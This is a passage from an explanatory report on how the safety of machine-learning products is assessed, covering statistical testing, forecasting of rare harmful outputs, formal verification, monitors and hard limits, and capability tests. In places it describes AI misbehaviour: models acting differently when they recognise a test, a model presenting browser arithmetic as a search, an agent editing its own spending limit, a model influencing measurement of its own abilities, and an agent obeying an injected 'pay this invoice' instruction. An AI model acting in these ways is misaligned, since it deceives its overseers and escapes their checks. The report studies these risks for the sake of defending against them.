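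Nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, yet when there are very few failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement from an assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

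Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Let ε be the very low death rate that the engineers aimed for, and p the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 percent of belief sits at a death rate just above p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death,

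odds that the cars are safe enough = odds before the test × e^(n(p − ε))

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the test must slightly more than double those odds. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident has odds of 1 to 9, so the test must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, more than RAND requires.

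This saving depends on other evidence to justify the 90 percent figure, such as verification of the backup system or the record of similar designs. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the rate is lower than the engineers' original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. Deaths also greatly increase the number of miles this method requires. If a fleet had 43 deaths, classical statistics would require about 5 billion miles to show that it was 20 percent safer than human drivers, and the conservative method would require 79 billion.

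Even with a good prior, testing can't practically demonstrate ultra-high reliability. With the same 90 percent belief that a system is 100 times better than required, the failure-free testing needed to demonstrate the aviation target falls from 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which would still take 86,000 years on one unit. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that a product's yearly chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe is below one in 100 million, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is below one in a million. By the formula above, ten years without a catastrophe would leave their confidence at almost exactly 90 percent.

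### Forecasting rare answers

A chatbot is much cheaper to test than a car, but it is also used far more often. If a company tests a million conversations and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad conversations could still be as high as 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that could mean 3,000 bad ones daily. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of behaviour too rare to appear in a test.

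A language model can answer the same request differently each time. If asked how to make a dangerous chemical, it may refuse almost every time but give a useful answer once in a million attempts, and an ordinary test would record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request, for example by computing how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests.

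The highest probability grew in a regular pattern. If it is written as one in 10 to the power k, then k shrinks by about the same fraction each time the number of requests rises tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, so k is 6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, so k is 5. Each further tenfold increase multiplies k by 5/6. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should then have about a one in 3,000 chance, and the riskiest of a billion about one in 47.

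The researchers used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because a company relying on them would think the risk is smaller than it is.

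The method depends on the pattern continuing. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten riskiest requests in each sample, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast, and they tested it only on sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample. They expect it to extend to billions of requests, but nobody could check that before release. Small errors also grow in the forecast. If the riskiest of 1,000 requests in the invented example had a one in 160,000 chance instead of one in 100,000, the forecast for a billion requests would fall from one in 47 to one in 160.

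Two methods from 2026 study rare outputs in different ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the first, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from that version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given request. If they instead took 500 samples from the original model and found no harmful answers, they could only set an upper limit of 60 in 10,000.

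Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare failures in stages. They send a model a batch of prompts, keep the ones that produce the worst answers, make variations on those, and repeat. If the first two stages each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts in the third batch produce answers bad enough to count as failures, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. They needed as few as 200 trials, but studied only answers that ran on far too long or repeated themselves. The prompts come from a mathematical recipe, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

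### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, which measures real use but doesn't try to capture the rarest behaviour. Its researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predictions with what happened after each release.

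The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. However, for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

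Simulating a model's deployment before release can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times daily. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and specially written tests to look for rare, severe behaviour. Those tests can find a failure, but they can't show how often it will occur.

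All these methods estimate the chance of a bad answer, not the chance of the further steps that would turn it into a catastrophe.

### Updates, new uses and similar tests

A clean record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. A strict assessor would therefore start counting again after every change. If a maker with a million units updates them monthly, each version gathers about 730 million hours of use. Under the strict rule, the ceiling on a single unit's failure rate then never gets below 4 in a billion per hour, however long the product has been on sale.

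Restarting the count of miles after every update discards useful evidence, since most updates change little. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of that evidence a company could keep. Suppose its cars have driven the 69 million clean miles that a confident assessor requires, and it then releases a new version or moves to a new city. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the change made nothing worse, another 19 million clean miles are enough. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the company needs 170 million, more than the original 69 million. This is because the assessor strongly believed in the first version's design but believes only that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies to Waymo's plans for new cities and a new vehicle.

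People also find new uses for a product. In OpenAI's replays, changes in what users asked caused less error than differences between the test environment and the real one. This is mildly reassuring, but the replays compared successive versions of the same chatbot over a few months, and they excluded business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files. Earlier conversations don't show how people will use a chatbot once a company gives it access to bank accounts.

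Attackers are a harder case because they search for prompts that a million ordinary users may never type. Jones and colleagues note that their forecasts don't cover real attackers' ability to adapt to a model's answers.

There can also be fewer independent tests than there seem to be. If a million test prompts are slight variations on 1,000 originals, and the model treats all the variations of an original alike, they count as only 1,000 tests. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000, not 3 in a million.

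*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when test results may not be independent, an assessor should in some cases be more confident in a system after a few failures than after none. A run without failures may mean that the system hardly ever fails, or that its failures come in long clusters, for example when a car drives into a storm, and the test missed them all. A few isolated failures, each followed by normal operation, make the second explanation less likely. Salako and Zhao also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run without failures can eventually reduce it further.

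### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that a conversation looks like a test and answer differently, whereas a brake controller can't distinguish a test track from a road. Littlewood and Strigini didn't have to consider this problem. OpenAI reports that some models reason in writing about what an evaluator would like and whether anyone will catch them misbehaving.

OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled ordinary safety and coding tests as tests almost 100 percent of the time, but gave that label to only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. It apparently could not distinguish replayed conversations from real ones.

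A model may recognise a test without behaving better during it. But if it does behave better, the tests it recognises don't measure its ordinary behaviour. If such a model passes a million tests and recognises 99.9 percent of them, only 1,000 count, and the ceiling on its failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000. The engineers wouldn't know this, because their records would still show a million passes.

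Models are good at spotting situations that testers have invented. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem for common behaviour, but it helps less with the situations that matter most for a catastrophe, such as an agent gaining access to a power grid's controls. These rarely appear in recorded conversations, so testers have to invent them.

Better simulations may narrow the gap. OpenAI replayed coding tasks that its employees had given to agents, with another model imitating the files, websites and programs that the agent would have used. At first, a model asked to pick out the imitation failed only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original files and a store of past responses, the failure rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. That realism came from copying tasks that had actually taken place,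 which isn't possible for situations that have never happened.

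## Mathematical proof, hard limits and independent safeguards

Test results and service records are evidence of how a system has behaved. Engineers can also argue that a system is safe because of how it was built. For example, a household fuse melts when too much current flows, so an electrician knows without service records that a toaster can't draw 100 amps for long through a 13-amp fuse. For machine learning, this kind of argument can rest on a mathematical proof about the model, or on a limit that holds however the model behaves.

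### What a verifier does

Most modern ML models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the model's weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs should meet, and tries to determine whether the condition holds for every input in the range. It returns a proof that it does, a counterexample that breaks the condition, or no answer if time runs out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between verifiers, in which a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points.

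A toy network shows how a verifier can cover every input without trying each one. It has one input x, between 0 and 2, and two units, and its output is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick check bounds each unit separately. The first unit is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so this check shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, y equals x, so it is at most 1. Above 1, y equals x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The claim therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

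### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the best advice for each situation in a table of about two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

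In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within a certain range of distances and flying towards the drone. They also tested a rule for when the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn. A network should then either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but they found inputs for which one network did neither.

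Each network has 300 units that can each be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer can check them one at a time, but the verifier can often use a rough bound to settle an enormous group at once, and it splits only the groups that the bound doesn't settle.

These proofs cover the network's advice, not the safety of the whole flight. If a sensor reports the wrong direction for an aircraft, the network may give advice that suits the reported direction but not the aircraft's actual position.

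### How large a network can be

The 2025 contest had 25 sets of problems, and they give an idea of what researchers now attempt.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the encounter |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predicted voltages and power flows stay within physical limits, or very nearly |
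| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one, several or all pixels don't change the label |

The contest set these problems, but verifiers did not necessarily solve them. The small vision transformers are the most similar to a chatbot, because language models are also transformers. Transformers are hard to verify, so the designers cut these networks down to two or three layers, and the networks label only about 60 percent of pictures correctly. A language model with 9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a few household devices, is more than 100,000 times larger.

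One contest entry, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method that works better on large networks, but it gives only a probability that the condition holds, which is again a statistical claim.

Even with a faster verifier, engineers would still need a claim to check. ACAS Xu's inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. A pedestrian has no such definition in terms of pixels, so the transformer problems test whether one particular picture keeps its label when each colour value shifts by up to 1/255 of its range. A proof covers only that picture and its near copies, not the other pictures a car's camera will take. For a chatbot, the claim might be that no conversation ever produces a usable recipe for a poison, but someone would have to define a usable recipe as a condition on strings of words.

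### Putting something simpler around the model

When nobody can verify a model, engineers can add a separate monitor that is simple enough to verify. Aircraft makers often pair a complex main channel, such as an autopilot, with a much simpler monitor that checks for unsafe behaviour and triggers a recovery. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, cites aviation guidelines that call for the strictest level of checking, level A, where a software failure could be catastrophic. The guidelines suggest that a level A system can combine a level A monitor with a main channel at level C, two levels lower.

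For an ML product, the safeguard can be a monitor that overrides the model, a cap on what the model can send, or a permission withheld from it. A monitor has to recognise danger, which may take only a few lines of code if the danger is that the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. But recognising a child half hidden by a parked van takes another trained model, which has all the problems of the first.

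A cap doesn't have to recognise anything. A missing permission is even simpler, because an agent with no password for an account and no other way in is kept out without any checking code that could fail.

### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

If the main channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the safeguard fails on one in 100, both fail on one in a million, but only if their failures are independent. They usually aren't. For example, fog that confuses a car's steering model may also blind its monitor. Engineers once hoped that running three versions of a program side by side, each failing once in 1,000 times, would cut the failure rate to one in a billion. Rushby reports that in experiments, shared failures were too common to ignore, and that engineers have largely abandoned the idea.

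Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply after all. They consider a safeguard so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(main channel fails on it) × P(safeguard is imperfect)

The system fails only when both channels fail, and a perfect safeguard never fails, so the system can fail only if the safeguard is imperfect. The formula gives an upper limit because it pessimistically assumes that an imperfect safeguard fails every time the main channel does. The multiplication works because whether the safeguard is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Fog, for example, can make both channels more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the safeguard is perfect.

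If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in 100 chance that the safeguard is imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million demands. Engineers could support the main channel's failure rate with about 30,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 3 million. The one in 100 figure is a judgment about a single program. It means roughly that if engineers wrote 100 such safeguards with equal care, about one would contain a flaw.

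### What the bound assumes

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict the formula to safeguards simple enough that they might be perfect, which excludes a trained model that checks another. Nobody expects Sentinel, the second agent that checks Meta's Muse, never to make a mistake, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and including it in the formula does not lower the probability of failure it gives. Sentinel may still stop many bad actions, but Meta would have to show that by testing.

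The formula also needs a safe state that either channel can reach without the other. A nuclear reactor has one, because either channel can shut it down. A robotaxi can stop, but in San Francisco hundreds of stopped robotaxis got in the way of fire engines and ambulances.

A program is correct if it meets its specification, but it is perfect only if the specification is also right. If the specification sets a $50 limit on each payment, code that always enforces the limit is correct, but a thief could still empty an account with a thousand $50 payments. Rushby thinks wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. A simple safety monitor takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe. Rushby points out that an error in those requirements is therefore a flaw in the safety case, and casts doubt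 on the whole system as well as the monitor.

In practice, an assessor can only estimate the two probabilities, and a single oversight can make both estimates wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the engineers missed a hazard that always defeats both channels. That possibility alone raises the system's failure probability to about one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit from the formula. Rushby describes adding an allowance for such common factors. The result then depends almost entirely on the size of that allowance.

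The main channel's failure rate of one in 10,000 applies to demands that arrive by chance, but an attacker who has found a prompt that makes it fail can send that prompt every time. A cautious analysis therefore sets the main channel's failure probability to 1, so the overall probability of failure is the safeguard's one in 100.

Finally, the main channel must be unable to alter the safeguard. An agent that can edit the configuration file containing its spending limit can raise the limit.

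### One safeguard in millions of copies

A failure limit of one in a million per demand may not be strict enough for a popular product, which faces a great many demands. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, imagine a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in total. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per trip, the chance that the system never fails in any of the cars is only 5 percent. But if there is a 99 percent chance that the system is perfect, there is at least a 99 percent chance of no failures, however many trips people make.

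No realistic amount of testing could support such a claim about billions of future trips. There is also a 1 percent chance that the safeguard has a flaw, which every copy would share. Suppose a product faces 10 million demands and its model fails on 1,000 of them. The safeguard has a 99 percent chance of stopping all 1,000 failures, but if it is flawed, it could in the worst case let them all through. That averages ten failures, or one per million demands, but they would all come from the same flaw, making them a common-cause failure. The safeguard can therefore limit the chance of a disaster over the product's whole life to one in 100, not one in a million.

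Better odds are hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini find it plausible to be more than 90 percent sure that a program is perfect when it does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and engineers have checked it with great care. They say the same of a program formally proved free of one particular kind of failure. An assessor could justify more confidence by looking at how similar programs have turned out. One rule puts the chance of failure after n successes in a row at 1/(n + 2), so lowering it to one in 100 would take 98 flawless predecessors. Bertolino and Strigini observed that nobody was collecting these statistics.

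A company can also add a second limit that is independent of the first. If a bank's software blocks large transfers from an agent's account, a flaw in the agent's payment cap does little harm unless the bank's software also has a flaw. If each limit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. This is one reason a limit run by another organization, such as a bank or an exchange, protects better than another check by the same company.

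### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from small components to a whole AI system and its surroundings. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
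- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A car's emergency brake is a simple case. The specification is that the car must never hit a stationary object ahead. The world model is a formula from school physics:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

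At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 5 metres before it starts braking and another 10 before it stops. If the brake is always triggered while the object is at least 15 metres away, the verifier can prove that the car stops in time. On ice, the deceleration might be only 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 55 metres. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it assumes the deceleration of a dry road.

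Engineers could extend the world model to cover ice, worn tyres and steep hills. Critics of the programme doubt that anyone could do the same for an open-ended product. If someone asked a personal agent to settle a dispute with a landlord, the world model would have to predict how the landlord, a lawyer and perhaps a court would react to the agent's emails. The specification would have to define mathematically which outcomes would wrong someone.

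Supporters reply that the world model can leave things uncertain. It could allow for any reaction from the landlord. Such a model would be easy to write and certainly true, but hardly any email would pass, because almost any email could conceivably provoke a harmful reaction. A narrower model would let more emails through, but its predictions about the landlord could be wrong. Supporters also expect AI to help write the world model and the specification, though people would still have to judge whether the results were right.

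Mistakes in a specification can be hard to spot. Rushby warns that a specification that contradicts itself can be used to prove anything, including that a dangerous system is safe. Even chip designers, who control every detail of their product, tend to use proof for the smaller parts of a design and randomised tests for the whole.

The programme is most convincing for products with a narrow job. For example, the specification for an agent that only schedules meetings could be that it never sends anything except invitations to people in its user's address book. Proving this would not require a model of how people behave, and the specification amounts to an ordinary hard limit on what the agent can do.

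### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Verifying a real program used to take experts years, but proof has recently become much faster for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs reuse, for example to open a compressed file. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

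The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of random data to try to make it crash. Anthropic turned the expected results of 239 such tests into mathematical statements that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof covers all of those inputs, of which a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction.

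OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude, because the core of a proof checker called Rocq tests every step and rejects any proof with a gap. The checker is another simple safeguard around an unproved model. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in a library called libexpat that reads a common file format, let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

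The statements cover a simplified computer, in which each test program runs as a single thread on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover faults that arise when several threads interact, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware malfunctions.

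The project also produced an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. Claude proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python should behave. The proof doesn't show that the description is accurate, which can only be checked by running Python itself. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95 percent of the time, and the 850 or so mismatches were known edge cases.

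Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and choosing what to model. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Python comparison supports their claim.

The library proofs secure the code around a model but don't cover the model's choices. Suppose an email agent opens attachments with one of these libraries. Within the limits of the proof, no attachment can crash the library or take over the computer through a memory error in it. But if an attachment contains the sentence "Pay this invoice today", the library will pass it on, and the agent may pay a fraudster even though every line of code has met its specification.

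The same methods can still strengthen a hard limit. Engineers have to choose the limit themselves, say $50 at a time and $500 a month, but if they then prove that the code between an agent and a bank never releases more, they reduce the chance that the safeguard is imperfect.

### Which products a hard limit can protect

A hard limit works best when a product can do its whole job without producing a dangerous output. A spam filter, for example, only needs to move messages. But any slow harm from a feed or a chatbot comes from outputs it is supposed to produce. A hard limit on a feed cannot distinguish a harmful ranking of permitted posts from a harmless one.

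In the table, catastrophe means mass death or the breakdown of a society. A "yes" is only as certain as the limit itself, so if a limit has a one in 100 chance of a flaw, the "yes" is at least 99 percent certain. The last column lists defeaters, the safety engineering term for reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

| Product | Hard limit | Can it exclude a catastrophe? | What would defeat it |
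|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Can only move messages between folders | Yes | Permission to delete or answer mail, or emergency warnings that go out only by email |
| Reader of medical scans | Can only add a flag for a doctor | Yes, while doctors still examine every scan | Doctors skip scans without a flag, and one fault misses the same disease everywhere |
| Feed | Can only reorder posts | Not if the harm builds up slowly | Years of small effects from permitted rankings |
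| Self-driving car | A separate brake monitor and a maximum speed | For one car, yes; for a fleet, only if no single update can change every monitor | A shared update, hazards the monitor can't detect, or stopped cars that block rescuers |
| Trading program | Caps on orders, and price limits at the exchange | It can stop a sudden collapse on one exchange, but not a wider financial crisis | Trading that moves to other venues, or losses that build up within the limits |
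| Chatbot | Can only choose from approved answers | Yes with fixed answers, no with free conversation | A user who acts on dangerous advice that a filter missed |
| Agent with few permissions | A payment cap, a fixed list of recipients and no other tools | Yes, for harm the agent does directly | A user who connects more accounts, an agent that can edit its own limits, or a flaw in every copy of the cap |
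| Agent with a browser and tools for running code | Bans on particular actions | No | A series of permitted actions with the same effect as a banned one |

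## Showing that a model lacks the ability

No hard limit covers everything an agent with a browser and tools for running code might do. Its maker may still be able to argue that the model lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, even if nothing restricted it. This is called an inability argument. For example, a chatbot that can't work out how to make a dangerous virus can't teach anyone to make one, however poor its filters are.

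In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expected AI companies to argue at first that their models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. As the models became more capable, the companies would turn to safeguards and then to evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's published tests make this change easy to follow, and they show the inability argument beginning to weaken within about a year.

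### From a named harm to a failed test

In Clymer and colleagues' version, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The company names an outcome it must prevent, such as a novice making a biological weapon with the model's help.
2. A red team, a group of experts who play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which a user or the model could bring this about if nothing restrained the model.
3. The red team works out which skills these plans need and designs easier stand-in tasks, called proxy tasks. A model that can't do the tasks shouldn't be able to carry out the plans.
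4. Engineers try hard to make the model succeed, for example by training it on examples of people doing the tasks.
5. The model still fails, so the company concludes that it lacks the ability.
6. The company argues that this will stay true for as long as the product is in use, even if people modify the model.

The list of plans is hard to defend because a red team is unlikely to think of everything that attackers will. Attackers may also build better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to organise its work. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a company could argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or watch for them and repeat the assessment.

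### Why the stand-in task should be easy

If any model able to cause a harm could also do a proxy task, then a model that fails the task can't cause the harm. In the same way, someone who can't boil an egg can't cook a wedding dinner. A task harder than causing the harm doesn't work as a proxy, because a model might fail it and still be dangerous.

Suppose assessors start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has the dangerous ability. They can choose between two tests (all the figures are invented):

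- The easy test is one that a dangerous model would fail 1 percent of the time and a harmless model 50 percent of the time. If the model fails it, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent.
- The hard test is one that a dangerous model would fail 60 percent of the time and a harmless model 99 percent of the time. If the model fails it, the chance drops only to about 6 percent.

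A model's failure on the easy test is much more reassuring, but harmless models often pass it. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 18 percent, so assessors cannot call it either safe or dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model falls below a threshold of concern, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. If a model passes a rule-out test, that shows only that the test is no longer useful. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

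### Getting the best out of the model

A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. It may refuse the task, so Anthropic also tests versions that were not trained to decline harmful requests. It may perform below its ability when a task looks like a test. The engineers may also have given it poor tools.

The last of these made a large difference in one test of Opus 4.6, in which the model had to speed up a piece of machine learning code. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, its best version ran 190 times faster than the original, which the company equates to slightly less than eight hours of an expert's work. With an experimental scaffold, the same model's best version ran 427 times faster, more than the speedup that would take an expert about 40 hours.

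A test can also miss an ability if it makes too few attempts. Anthropic ran each of its tests of AI research skill 30 times and usually reported the best result. By the 3/n rule, 30 failures in a row would put the success rate below about 10 percent. But an attacker may be able to use a model that succeeds much less often. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running a program to see whether it works, could ask 1,000 times and keep the answers that succeed, even if only one in 100 does.

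Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that a model with harmful goals could influence the measurement of its own abilities.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary release

Anthropic's safety policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. Level 3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to be far enough below that threshold to need only Level 2 safeguards.

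Claude Opus 4 followed in May. It did clearly better on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", so it applied the standard as a precaution, without having decided that the model needed it. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy allowed it to use stricter safeguards than it was sure a model required.

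The new safeguards included separate models, called classifiers, that monitor requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. They also included better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic was still confident enough in the inability argument to rule out the need for Level 4.

OpenAI took the same kind of precaution with ChatGPT agent that July and with GPT-5 in August. It extended the precaution to cover hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

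These decisions put part of the cannot-exclude argument into practice. The companies added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, but they released the product even though they could not rule danger out.

### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

By February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, many of the company's tests had saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for them to show that it lacked an ability.

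| Test | Level that would end the rule-out | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for human experts | 48.3% |
| Six short tasks in computational biology | A separate minimum for each task | Passed all six, the first Claude model to do so |
| Speeding up machine learning code | 100 times faster | 427 times faster at best |
| A set of small AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.613 |
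| Hard software repairs | More than 22.5 of 45 solved on average | 21.24 |
| Experts planning how to reconstruct a virus with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 on average | 6.6 |

The software repairs show that tests can't always be ranked by difficulty. Anthropic used the repairs to test for a lower threshold, the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It used the code-speeding task and the research projects to test for a higher one, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 narrowly failed the test for the lower threshold and passed most of those for the higher one. Anthropic was right not to conclude from the failure that the model lacked the greater ability. A model may be bad at one kind of supposedly easy task and good at harder ones, and a score can also stay low because a test marks correct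 answers wrong.

Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither the research threshold nor the next weapons threshold. It called its case on research "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the research threshold in the near future.

### Trials with people

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot would help a person by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing what they achieve. The chatbot's own test score doesn't directly show this.

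In one of Anthropic's trials, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological procedures. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

In the trial in the table's last row, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. The group using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical errors per plan, the Opus 4.6 group had three days and averaged 6.6, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the time allowed could explain the whole pattern, and the results don't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

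In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered closer to what people would need in a real laboratory. All three averages were above both figures, so the change did not affect the verdict on these models. But if a later model's users averaged three errors, that would no longer count as a warning sign.

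These trials tested written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning them to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance.

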